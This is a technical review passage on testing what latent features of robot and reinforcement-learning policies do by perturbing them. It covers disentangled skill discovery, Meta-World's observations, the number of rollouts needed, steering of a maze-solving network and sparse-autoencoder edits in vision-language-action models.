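To check the result, Lee and colleagues fixed the starting positions of the object and the gripper, ran the policy on a full factorial grid of values for (z₁, z₂), and plotted where the object went. They also computed the correlation between each feature and the object's final position. For comparison, they used SkewFit, an earlier method that learns a goal code from images without labels, and swept whichever of its features correlated best with the object's true position. The table shows averages over five seeds with 95% confidence intervals.

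| Objects on the table | Final position | SkewFit | Trained with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| 1 | y | 0.66 ± 0.17 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| 2 | x | 0.59 ± 0.50 | 0.69 ± 0.37 |
| 2 | y | 0.44 ± 0.68 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| 3 | x | 0.44 ± 1.05 | 0.78 ± 0.11 |
| 3 | y | 0.38 ± 1.44 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |

The comparisons clearly helped with the y position of a single object. With two or three objects, their average advantage is larger, but SkewFit's results vary so much between seeds that some of its intervals are wider than the full range of a correlation. That variation fits what Locatello and colleagues found for images.

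The correlations don't show that each feature controls only one coordinate. In an even grid, z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated, so if the final position were x = z₁ + 0.5z₂, the correlation between z₁ and x would be 1/√1.25, or 0.89. That equals the best result with three objects, even though z₂ would have half as much influence on x as z₁. A code rotated by 45 degrees would give a correlation of 0.71, slightly above the 0.69 for x with two objects. A policy that often missed its goals would also give low correlations. Reporting the correlation between z₂ and x would help distinguish mixed features from random misses, because random misses would leave it near zero. The plotted paths are better evidence, since Lee and colleagues found that varying one feature moved the object along one axis.

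The results also show why it is worth running the policy and not just inspecting the encoder. With three objects, the encoder's features had correlations of 0.96 with the object's x position in the image and 0.92 with its y position. When the policy had to move the object to a position given by the same features, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.89. The features therefore represented the x position almost perfectly, but setting them gave noticeably less control over it.

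About 1,000 labeled comparisons were enough for correlations of roughly 0.8 or more between features and factors in a scene with three objects and changing light. With 5% of the labels wrong, the correlations stayed around 0.8, but with 10% wrong they fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. Lee and colleagues also trained an encoder on photographs of a real robot arm with five blocks, where the correlations for four of the blocks were between 0.63 and 0.75. They didn't train a policy on that robot, so this result doesn't show what the code could control.

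### Skills with one part for each factor

Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to policies that learn without task rewards. Their method, DUSDi, starts from a state that a person has already divided into factors. For a car, these could be its speed, its steering and its headlights. The skill code has one part per factor, and each part is a whole number from 1 to k. Training maximises

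J = Σᵢ [ I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) − λ I(S₋ᵢ; Zᵢ) ],

where I is mutual information, Sᵢ is factor i, Zᵢ is the part of the code assigned to it, and S₋ᵢ is all the other factors together. The first term is high when the state of the headlights reveals the value of the headlight part. The second is a penalty that grows when speed and steering reveal it too.

Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and require it to be below 1 because some side effects are unavoidable. To move an object with a tool, an agent has to move the tool. If the penalty were as large as the reward, the policy might learn to leave the object alone.

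Two networks for each part estimate the two terms. One predicts Zᵢ from factor i, and the other predicts it from the rest of the state. They work much like the inference network of Hausman and colleagues, but each receives only some of the state, and this restriction ties Zᵢ to factor i. Both networks give a lower bound on mutual information. That is safe for the term that training should increase, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is a weakness for the penalty, because the policy is not penalized for side effects the network fails to detect.

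They measured separation in three environments:

- 2D Gunner, in which a point moves around a plane, collects ammunition and shoots at targets. Its state has 7 numbers in 3 factors.
- Multi-Particle, in which one controller moves 10 agents that interact with 10 stations. Its state has 70 numbers in 20 factors.
- iGibson, a simulated household robot with a state of 42 numbers in 4 factors and an action of 11 numbers.

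Each trained policy ran for 100,000 steps, with a completely new code drawn every 50 steps, so all the parts varied together. *Disentanglement* measured how far each part affected only one factor, and *informativeness* measured how accurately the whole code predicted the states the agent reached. The baseline had a code of the same shape, but its training rewarded only the mutual information between the whole code and the whole state.

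| Environment | Disentanglement, DUSDi | Disentanglement, baseline | Informativeness, DUSDi | Informativeness, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Gunner | 0.864 | 0.016 | 0.897 | 0.821 |
| Multi-Particle | 0.705 | 0.002 | 0.849 | 0.791 |
| iGibson | 0.833 | 0.017 | 0.854 | 0.752 |

The baseline's informativeness is the most relevant result for perturbing an ordinary policy. Its codes predicted behaviour nearly as well as DUSDi's, so it had learned distinct and repeatable skills. But the individual parts of its codes had almost no separate meaning, so varying one part would have changed several factors at once.

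Counting the possible assignments explains why this happens. In 2D Gunner, the code has three parts with five values each, which makes 125 skills. The baseline's objective has the same value for all of the roughly 2 × 10²⁰⁹ ways to assign 125 behaviours to the 125 codes. Even if the behaviours are all the combinations of three factors with five settings each, only about 10 million assignments give every part its own factor. Shuffling the assignments of a whole-number code is analogous to rotating a continuous code.

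Experiments also need far fewer trials when the parts are separate. Hu and colleagues point out that if the factors don't affect one another, k trials are enough, where k is the number of values each part can take. The experimenter sets every part to 1, then every part to 2, and so on, and reads the effect of each part from its own factor. For the ten-part code in Multi-Particle, this takes five runs instead of the 9.8 million needed to try every combination. When the factors do affect one another, the experimenter has to try more combinations. For example, a robot's hand has to reach a computer mouse before moving it, so the effect of the part for the mouse depends on the part for the hand. No training objective can remove this interaction, because it comes from the environment.

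Hu and colleagues used only three seeds per environment and scored the policies against the same factors they had used for training. The scores therefore show that the training achieved its aim, but not that those factors were the best way to describe the behaviour. There is some independent evidence that the division was useful. When a second policy learned new tasks by choosing among the finished skills, DUSDi outperformed earlier methods on tasks that required controlling several things together. It made little difference on a simulated walker that only had to move around.

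### Side effects that a sweep cannot detect

Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, found a gap in DUSDi's penalty that also applies to perturbation experiments. In their example, a robot arm is near a cup of coffee, and one part of the code is supposed to control the gripper's position. If every value of that part makes the arm knock over the cup, the cup's state gives no information about the value, so the mutual information between them is zero. DUSDi's penalty is then also zero, so the arm is not penalized for knocking over the cup.

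An experimenter who swept that part would miss the accident for the same reason. They would see the same spilled coffee at every value and conclude that the feature has no effect on the cup. To notice the accident, they would also have to compare the end of each run with its beginning.

Colaço Carr and colleagues built that comparison into training. Their penalty depends on how much factors outside a skill's target differ between the skill's start and end. They tested it in three small grid worlds. In one, MudWorld, an agent can't reach the treasure without getting muddy, and it spreads mud until it washes in a puddle. The DUSDi skills for collecting treasure left the agent muddy, while the new skills included a wash. A second policy then had to collect the treasure and leave fewer than five muddy cells. It learned to do this only with the new skills, and it failed with those too when the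 experimenters set the penalty to zero. Because the worlds were so small and every skill had a single target, the study is better evidence of the gap in DUSDi than of how well the penalty would work on a robot.

### A measure that needs no known factors

Disentanglement scores and correlation with an object's position both require a list of true factors. *Training and Evaluation of Deep Policies Using Reinforcement Learning and Generative Models* (Ghadirzadeh, Poklukar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure that doesn't. In its experiments, robot arms shoot a hockey puck or throw a basketball. A generative model turns a code of 2, 3 or 6 numbers into a complete sequence of motor commands, which for hockey means 7 joints over 69 time steps. The true factors of such a sequence are hard to identify.

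Their test reverses the usual perturbation. It holds one feature still and varies the others:

1. Fix feature zᵢ at one of five values, draw the other features at random 10,000 times, and generate the motor sequences. Doing this for all five values gives 50,000 sequences.
2. Generate another 50,000 sequences with every feature drawn at random.
3. Compute the *precision*, which is the share of the restricted sequences that resemble some unrestricted one, and the *recall*, which is the share of the unrestricted sequences that resemble some restricted one.
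4. Subtract recall from precision.

If zᵢ controls something important, fixing it removes most of the variety, so recall is low and the score is close to 1. If zᵢ does nothing, the restricted set is as varied as the full one, and the score is close to 0.

The measure clearly identifies unused features. One hockey model with two features had a recall of 0.025 when the experimenters fixed one feature and 1.000 when they fixed the other, so the second feature did nothing. The policy using this model left the puck about 27 cm from its target at best. In another model, the two features scored 0.967 and 0.945, and the best policy came within 4 cm. Across nine hockey models of this type, the average score of the two best features correlated at 0.98 with the policy's performance. For basketball, the correlation was only 0.13, partly because nearly all the models scored high.

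Despite its name, *disentanglement with precision and recall* can't reliably distinguish features with separate meanings from rotated mixtures of them. In a model where one feature sets how far the puck goes to the left or right and the other sets its distance, fixing the left-right feature at five values confines the puck to five parallel lines. After a 45-degree rotation of the code, fixing one feature at five values confines the puck to five diagonal lines, which cover about as little of the table. Both versions would get similar scores, though only the original has features with separate meanings. Ghadirzadeh and colleagues note that the measure also can't show whether two features control the same aspect of the outcome unless the robot carries out the motions.

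### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods keep DUSDi's one part per factor but change how the policy learns each part. *SUSD* (Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) replaces mutual information with a reward for covering distance. Mutual information requires only that skills be distinguishable, so a policy can satisfy it with small, static differences. The larger movements that a distance reward encourages should also be easier to tell apart from chance in a sweep.

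*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) applied the approach to a four-legged robot. The user defines the factors and can choose a different learning method for each. The policy also receives a set of weights that determine which factor has priority when two conflict. The skills worked on the real robot without further training, which goes well beyond DUSDi's simulated environments, and the paper describes the resulting behaviours as interpretable by people. The weights complicate a perturbation experiment because the effect of one part of the code may depend on them, so an experimenter has to report them along with the rest of the baseline.

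All these methods need someone to supply the factors. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) identifies this as the main restriction on earlier work and tries to learn independently controllable variables from camera images. Hu and colleagues had already trained DUSDi on images of Multi-Particle, using a separate network to pick out the objects, and it performed similarly to DUSDi trained on the true state. Those images show coloured circles on a plain background, so the objects are easy to find.

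### Using a known answer to test the method

These studies assumed that perturbing a feature reveals what it does, and used perturbation to evaluate policies. Because these policies' features have known meanings, unlike those of an ordinary policy, they could also be used to test how well perturbation identifies what a feature does. For example, an experimenter who hasn't been told which part of a DUSDi code belongs to which factor could vary one part at a time, write down a meaning for each, and count how many are correct.

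A short program placed in front of the same policy can create harder tests. It can shuffle which codes produce which skills, add a feature that the program ignores, or duplicate a feature so that either copy is enough to switch on a skill. The right answer is known in every case. If an analyst still finds a simple meaning for each feature after the shuffle, their standards are too loose.

A good result on such a test applies only to similar policies. Training features to be separate removes much of the mixing and redundancy that make one-at-a-time results misleading, so these policies are close to the easiest case. The four-feature policies of Kumar and colleagues had no such training, so success on DUSDi would provide little evidence about whether z₁ separates top-left from bottom-right.

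For a policy without known factors, an experimenter can still perturb combinations of features instead of only the individual features that training happened to produce. In the 45-degree example, measuring how far each feature moves the point sideways and upward gives four numbers, from which the experimenter can calculate the combination that moves it in one direction only. Raising u₁ and u₂ by 0.71 each moves the point 1 to the right. This method works where the effects add up. It recovers left-right and up-down because the experimenter chose to measure those directions, so the result doesn't show that they have a special role in the policy.

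## Why large observation and action spaces make the method hard to apply

Kumar and colleagues plotted the perturbed paths of two points in a plane, but for the robot arm they reported only average causal effects on reward. They wrote that the perturbation method "might not be feasible" for Meta-World because its observations and actions are too complex to visualize simply.

Meta-World's vectors are larger than the point's, but they aren't enormous. According to Farama Foundation's *Action Space*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, an action is four numbers between −1 and 1. Three set how far the gripper should move in each direction, and the fourth opens or closes it. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, list the 39 numbers in an observation:

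| Count | Content |
|---|---|
| 3 | Position of the gripper |
| 1 | How far the gripper is open |
| 7 | Position (3) and orientation (4) of the first object |
| 7 | Position and orientation of the second object |
| 18 | All of the above, one step earlier |
| 3 | Position of the goal |

Much of the observation can be left out of a plot. The 18 earlier values repeat the previous step, the goal doesn't move, and in a task with one object the entries for a second object are zero. That leaves 11 numbers that change during a run. An experimenter could plot the gripper's path in three dimensions or watch a video, but no single plot can show a curve in 11 dimensions.

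The path also doesn't always show which actions the policy took, as in the corridor. For example, a gripper that pushes against a stuck drawer can receive a large command and barely move.

The arm's task code still had four features, like the codes for the points, so each task needed no more perturbations than before. Kumar and colleagues could have run the sweep, but they lacked a readable picture of the result.

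### Features, scenes and behaviour

Three kinds of complexity can make the method hard to apply, and a system can have one without the others. The policy may have many latent features, it may face many different scenes, or its behaviour may be too rich to plot.

More features mean more experiments, and many more if the experimenter also tests combinations. This wasn't the obstacle for the arm.

With more scenes, the experimenter has to repeat each edit in many situations. The point with four goals always starts at the centre, so one set of paths covers its normal starting conditions. Meta-World varies the positions of objects and goals, and McLean and colleagues ran each trained policy on 50 goal positions per task. Suppose an edit reduces success from 45 of those 50 positions to 40. The arm may have become slightly clumsier everywhere, or it may now fail in one corner of the table and work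 perfectly elsewhere, and the average could be the same. Repeating the same layouts would distinguish the two cases, but a claim about what the feature does in general needs many different layouts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly argues that evidence that a policy handles unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, not on how many rollouts they ran.

When a policy's behaviour is complex, as with large robot policies, the experimenter must decide in advance what to measure. For a drawer task, the measures might be the drawer's final position, the time of first contact and the gripper's greatest distance from the handle. An experimenter who recorded only the final position would miss an edit that made the arm slam the drawer, because the drawer would still end up in the same place. Plotting a path in the plane requires fewer such choices, because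 a reader can notice changes in the plot that nobody expected.

Reward is one possible measure, but its scale in Meta-World depends on the software version. McLean and colleagues found that the benchmark had used two sets of reward functions and that researchers had compared results across them. In the pick-and-place task, the older reward reaches about 1,200 per step on success, while the newer one ranges from 0 to 10. The same change in behaviour could therefore produce a causal effect of hundreds of units with the older reward and a few units with the newer one.

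The arm may also get part of its instructions from the observation instead of the task code. According to McLean and colleagues, the policy observes the goal's position in multi-task training, so the code only has to specify which task to perform, and changing it doesn't necessarily change where the arm aims. If the code has four numbers and the observation has 39, about nine tenths of the policy's inputs come from the observation.

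### How small changes grow during a rollout

Each action changes the next observation, so an edit that barely alters one action can alter the whole run. A simple model shows how much this depends on the policy's ability to correct itself. Let eₜ be the distance between the gripper's positions in the perturbed and unperturbed runs after t steps. If the edit adds a push of size δ at every step, and the policy and environment together multiply the existing distance by c, then

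eₜ₊₁ = c·eₜ + δ.

With a push of 1 mm and a run of 50 steps, the outcomes are very different:

| Multiplier c | What happens to an existing deviation | Distance after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The policy corrects a tenth of it | 10 mm |
| 1.0 | It persists | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | It grows by a tenth | about 1,160 mm |

Because the edit is the same in all three rows, a large final effect may mean that the task is unstable rather than that the feature is important. Contact with objects makes this problem worse. If the gripper catches a handle when it is 9 mm off target but misses when it is 11 mm off, two nearly identical edits can give opposite results.

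An experimenter can separate an edit's immediate effect from its accumulated effect by recording the observations from an unperturbed run, feeding each one to the policy with and without the edit, and comparing the actions. This requires no new rollouts. It can't predict where a perturbed run would have gone, because the observations in that run would soon have differed, so measuring the accumulated effect still requires perturbed rollouts.

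### How many rollouts it takes

When the experimenter can't read a path, the usual substitute is a success rate, which takes many runs to estimate. Suppose the unperturbed policy succeeds 90% of the time and an edit reduces this to 80%. The number of rollouts needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For 0.9 and 0.8 the result is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 rollouts.

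Measured success rates vary more by chance when the true rate is closer to 0.5, so comparing policies there takes more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a figure of about 356 trials per policy to distinguish a success rate of 0.6 from 0.7 at the same error rates.

A sweep of the arm's task code could use four features, four new values for each and five tasks, which makes 80 conditions. At 200 rollouts per condition, the sweep needs 16,000 rollouts, plus 1,000 unperturbed ones for comparison. This is feasible in simulation. If a rollout lasts 200 steps, the 80 conditions take 3.2 million steps, compared with the 25 million (1,000 rounds of 25,000) that Kumar and colleagues used to train the policy. On a real robot, 16,000 one-minute runs would take 11 days without a break.

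Some methods describe a network's internal activity with a dictionary of many features instead of a short code. With 1,024 features, one edit to each, and a single task, the experiment needs about 205,000 rollouts. At one minute per rollout, this would take 142 days on a real robot.

Robotics studies usually run far fewer rollouts. *PhAIL* (2026), a real-robot benchmark, puts the usual number at 10 to 20 per condition. With 20 rollouts, the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting an edit's effect only if the edit lowers success from 90% to about 54% or lower. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a more careful team at the Toyota Research Institute, which used 50 rollouts per task on hardware and 200 in simulation. With 50 rollouts, success must still fall to about 68% for the same chance of detection. A perturbation study of that size would detect features that break the policy but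 miss most of those with smaller effects.

#### False positives

Testing many edits also produces false positives. If no edit has any effect and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, 80 tests produce four false positives on average, and 1,024 tests produce about 51. Someone who looks only at those 51 could easily find plausible meanings for several of them.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each test then needs stronger evidence, and so more rollouts.

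| | Arm's task code | Dictionary of features |
|---|---|---|
| Edits tested | 80 | 1,024 |
| Rollouts without the correction | 16,000 | 205,000 |
| Expected false findings if no edit works | 4 | 51 |
| Rollouts per edit with the correction | about 450 | about 600 |
| Total with the correction | about 36,000 | about 614,000 |

An approach that takes less compute is to screen every edit with a few runs and then retest the most promising ones. The retest must use new runs, because some edits will have looked strong in the first round only by chance. Screening will still miss many small effects.

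#### Getting more from each run

Pairing the runs can greatly reduce the number needed. The experimenter starts the perturbed and unperturbed policies from the same state, with the same random numbers, and counts the pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose again that success falls from 90% to 80%. If the edit only turns successes into failures, 10% of the pairs disagree and about 76 pairs are enough. If the two outcomes in a pair are unrelated, 26% disagree and the experimenter needs about 200 pairs, which is as many runs as without pairing. Pairing is likely to help most with edits that have small effects in simulation, where most of the paired runs stay close together. Very small effects still take many runs to detect, however. *PhAIL* estimates that detecting a difference of five percentage points takes 600 to 1,500 pairs.

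An experimenter can also stop running trials early once the answer is clear. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing robot policies that reduces the number of trials by up to 32% at equal accuracy. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) explains that such tests can't eliminate most of the trials, because a success or failure is a very noisy measurement whichever test is used. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) therefore combines early stopping with a graded score for how well the robot did. In a perturbation experiment, the score could be the drawer's distance from its target, which would distinguish an arm that nearly closed the drawer from one that never reached it, although both count as failures.

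### A network that sees images but moves through a maze

A policy with a very large observation can still be easy to study. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that steers a mouse towards a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, and it observes a 64 × 64 colour image, or 12,288 numbers, more than 300 times as many as Meta-World provides. But it has only five actions, one for each direction and one for doing nothing, and its behaviour is a path through a maze.

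The network has no task code, so the experiment perturbed features inside it. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

The mouse's choice depended on the maze's layout. In 5,239 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from only three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. An edit might therefore have had an effect in one maze but not in another.

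#### Finding the cheese channels

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at the grids while moving the cheese around and found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location.

This is only a correlation, so they tested it by *resampling*. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the activity of the 11 channels, and inserted it into a run on the first maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise the mouse should act as though the cheese had moved to its location in the second maze. Each channel's inserted pattern is also one that the network produces on a real maze, although its combination with the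 rest of the layer may be new.

Across 200 mazes, inserting activity from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The gap is good evidence that the channels influence the choice through the cheese's location, and the 11% suggests that they also carry something else.

A second test gives a weaker result. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square:

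| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location changed, which supports the interpretation. But replacing them had more effect than replacing random channels even when the location stayed the same, so they also carry other information. The percentages are small partly because the average includes many squares where the mouse has no real choice.

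#### Sending the mouse somewhere else

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5, a value they had chosen by trying a range on one maze. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the activation's position in the grid, even when the cheese was elsewhere. Changing one activation out of 32,768 was enough to redirect the mouse, though not to every location.

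To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated a *normalised path probability*. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the shortest path to the target:

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · ... · π(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁)]^(1/n).

On mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The difference looks small because taking the root removes the compounding. On a path of 20 steps, a score of 0.647 means a probability of 0.647²⁰, or about 0.00016, of following the shortest path. A score of 0.695 gives about 0.0007, about four times as high. The mouse can recover from a wrong move, so its chance of eventually arriving is higher than either figure.

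The edits raised the score at every distance from the usual route to the top-right corner, but squares far from that route remained harder to target. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese outside the 11 channels. Single changes can miss this redundancy, and editing one channel more strongly didn't make up for leaving the others unedited.

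They also tried a broader edit using a *cheese vector*, the difference between the layer's activity with and without the cheese. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to choose the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse to the corner when added but did not repel it when subtracted. An experimenter who tried only adding or only subtracting could have dismissed one of the vectors as irrelevant.

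#### Why the results are readable

Within one maze, the mouse's position is the only part of the state that changes, so Mini and colleagues could place the mouse on each open square, compute the action probabilities, and draw them as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of going right minus that of going left, and its vertical part is up minus down. One picture shows the policy's behaviour in every state of that maze, without rollouts or sampling error. The mazes also contain no loops, so each square has exactly one shortest path to it and the path probability is well defined.

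The arm has neither advantage. Only 11 numbers change in a one-object task, but trying just ten values for each would give 100 billion states, and a gripper can reach a handle along countless routes. So the size of the observation does not prevent a readable picture, although Mini and colleagues still had to test many mazes because the scenes varied.

### Changing an agent's goals through its weights

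*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a later attempt to redirect an agent in a more complex environment. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million weights, plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which it gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The experimenter trained linear probes on the agent's internal activity to predict what it would do next, such as which item it would gather. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation did about as well. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activity did not make it pursue other goals.

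The second approach changed the agent's weights. The experimenter trained copies of the agent further on narrower rewards, such as only for killing cows or only for making torches, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original agent to match the fully retrained copy's performance on the new reward.

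The plots in this study show total reward over 1,000 episodes, because a path across the map wouldn't show whether the agent was hunting cows or looking for coal. A reward given only for cows shows clearly whether the agent kills more of them, but not whether it plans a hunt or just attacks any cow it happens to meet. The experimenter considers the second more likely.

This success doesn't help much with the search for meaningful features. The weights came from further training, so the experimenter had to specify each goal in advance and could not discover an unknown one by trying edits. Unlike in the four-goal experiment, though, the experimenter also tested inserting the weights for two goals together, and the agent mostly pursued both.

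### The goal code is only one input

Even a complete set of perturbations to a task code would not test the rest of the policy's input. In September 2026, Sakib and colleagues compared the two kinds of input by giving policies similar information about either the goal or the agent's current position.

They assigned each cell of a large maze a list of 256 random numbers. The list identifies the cell but contains nothing about distances or directions. In one condition, the policy for a simulated four-legged robot received the list for the goal's cell in place of the usual goal code. In another, it received the list for its own cell, in addition to its normal observation. Success rates under one learning algorithm were:

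| Training input | Success |
|---|---|
| Learned goal code | 32.2% |
| Exact distances as the goal code | 30.0% |
| Random list as the goal code | 31.9% |
| Random list for the robot's own cell | about 71.5% |

Using the same kind of list as a goal code made no noticeable difference, but using it to describe the robot's position added 39.6 points. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the first list replaced an input while the second was an extra one. But making the network wider didn't help, so the gain doesn't seem to come from extra capacity.

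Only two of the 29 numbers in the robot's observation give its position in the maze. Sakib and colleagues found that the lists helped because they made nearby positions easier for the network to tell apart. They got an even better result, 83.9%, with a method that requires no map: adding sines and cosines of the two coordinates to the observation.

Sakib and colleagues trained new policies for every condition, as they did with the corrupted goal codes, so these experiments compare training inputs and don't perturb a finished policy. The results don't imply that a trained policy ignores its goal code. A policy trained with random lists still needs the list to identify its goal, and swapping in another goal's list after training could well send it to that other goal. The results also don't extend to every environment. None of the changes helped in a maze task where the policy moves a point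 and its whole observation is four numbers. On two robot-arm tasks, Sakib and colleagues tested a related change, in which the policy uses its state to select parts of the goal code. This reduced success on one task and didn't improve it on the other.

An experimenter can also perturb the observation to find out how a trained policy uses it. For the arm, the experimenter could leave the drawer in place but add 5 cm to the drawer position that the policy receives. If the gripper then reaches 5 cm to the side, the policy relies on that number. Such edits are easy to interpret in Meta-World because every entry in the observation has a known meaning, unlike the entries in the task code. They can also expose interactions between the code and the observation. For instance, a feature of the code might affect the gripper only when the object is within reach, which an experimenter could not discover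 by varying the code in a single scene.

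## Evidence from editing single features in large robot policies

Many large robot policies have no short task code to vary. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a network that turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state into movements. The instruction specifies the task, and the network represents it with thousands of numbers in each of many layers, so an experimenter has to find features inside the network before changing one and watching the robot.

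*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes two common VLA designs. In OpenVLA, a language model takes the image and the instruction and outputs each action as seven *tokens*, the units that language models process and produce. Each token has one of 256 possible values. In π0.5, a vision-language network called PaliGemma processes the images and text. A second network, the *action expert*, uses input from PaliGemma's layers to generate a series of continuous movements.

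Every layer holds one vector for each token, and in OpenVLA each vector has 4,096 numbers. Researchers have usually assumed that these numbers are poor features to perturb individually, because a network represents more quantities than a vector has numbers, so each number helps represent several quantities.

### Sparse autoencoders and scaled edits

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a layer's vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, used SAEs of this form:

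z = TopK(Wh + b) and ĥ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + c.

Here h is the layer's vector, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is that feature's fixed direction. TopK keeps the largest strengths, about 64 per vector, and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Training uses no labels, so the features start out unnamed, like the coordinates of a task code.

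To perturb feature i, the experimenter multiplies its strength by a number α and adds only the resulting change to the layer:

h′ = h + (α − 1)zᵢdᵢ.

At α = 0 the feature disappears, at α = 1 nothing changes, and above 1 the feature becomes stronger. If zᵢ is 4, α = 0 subtracts 4dᵢ from the layer and α = 1.5 adds 2dᵢ.

A simpler method would replace h with the whole edited reconstruction, but this also discards whatever the SAE failed to capture. That loss can ruin a policy even when no feature is edited. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, yet replacing h with ĥ reduced success from 68.0% to zero. At layer 31, success fell to 34.8%. Small errors can change which of the 256 values a token takes. The robot then often stops moving, so the next image looks the same and the policy stays stuck. π0.5 has no such tokens, and its success rate stayed above 95% at every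 layer tested.

A scaled feature still rises and falls as the policy computes it, whereas do(zᵢ = a) holds the feature at one value for the whole rollout. Scaling also can't switch on an inactive feature, because α times zero is zero, as Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. To find out what an inactive feature would do, the experimenter has to set its value or add its direction.

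### Earlier ways of steering

Researchers perturbed units inside robot controllers before VLAs became common. Policy Dissection, a 2022 method, matched individual units in trained controllers to movements such as turning, then activated the units to produce those movements on demand.

Häon and colleagues applied a similar idea to VLAs in 2025. They used the model's vocabulary to find neurons associated with relevant words. Holding those neurons at fixed values changed the robot's speed and how high it lifted its gripper. In 2026, Swann and colleagues used SAE features of π0.5 to influence which object a real robot chose when given an empty instruction.

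Buurmeijer and colleagues start from a quantity they want to control, such as the gripper's movement. They average a layer's vectors into one vector x and fit a linear formula, ŷ = w·x + b, that predicts the quantity. If the prediction is below the lowest acceptable value, y_min, they add the smallest vector that corrects it:

u = (y_min − ŷ)w / |w|².

On π0.5, this method kept the quantity within the desired range more often, with little loss of task performance and only about 1% more computation. It works well for controlling something the experimenter can already measure and label, but it can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for.

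### Choosing features by events

About 2,600 features in OpenVLA's layer 31 SAE were ever active, too many to test one by one with enough rollouts, so Jin and colleagues first ranked them using moments when the robot's movement changed. The tasks came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They trained separate SAEs for each group on activity from 50 rollouts per task.

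1. Take the gripper's path and find the smallest set of points that, joined by straight lines, stay close to the whole path. These points are the *keyframes*. A typical rollout had between four and seven.
2. For each keyframe, combine a description of five nearby camera images with the gripper's position, whether it is open, and how far the rollout has progressed.
3. Group similar keyframes from the same task into *events*, such as a grasp or a release, and discard any event that occurs in fewer than half of the rollouts.
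4. Score each feature by how closely its strength follows one of three patterns within five steps of the keyframe: a brief peak, a step up or a step down.

The score subtracts each pattern's average, so a constant feature scores zero however strong it is. A feature that jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment of grasping scores about 1.65, and one that jumps from 100 to 102 scores twice as high because its jump is twice as large.

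The method finds keyframes from the gripper's path alone. If an object slips while the gripper continues in a straight line, the method may not mark a keyframe at that moment, and a feature that responds to slipping could get a low score.

For comparison, Jin and colleagues also ranked features by average strength near events and, separately, by average strength over the whole task. A fourth set contained randomly chosen active features.

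### What happened when single features were silenced

Jin and colleagues zeroed one feature at a time for the whole rollout. They tested the top five features in each OpenVLA ranking and the top three in each π0.5 ranking, with five rollouts per task. The table gives average success rates, with ranges over four layers for the two parts of π0.5.

| Where the edit was made | No edit | Ranked by events | Ranked by strength over the task | Random |
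|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, PaliGemma | about 96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

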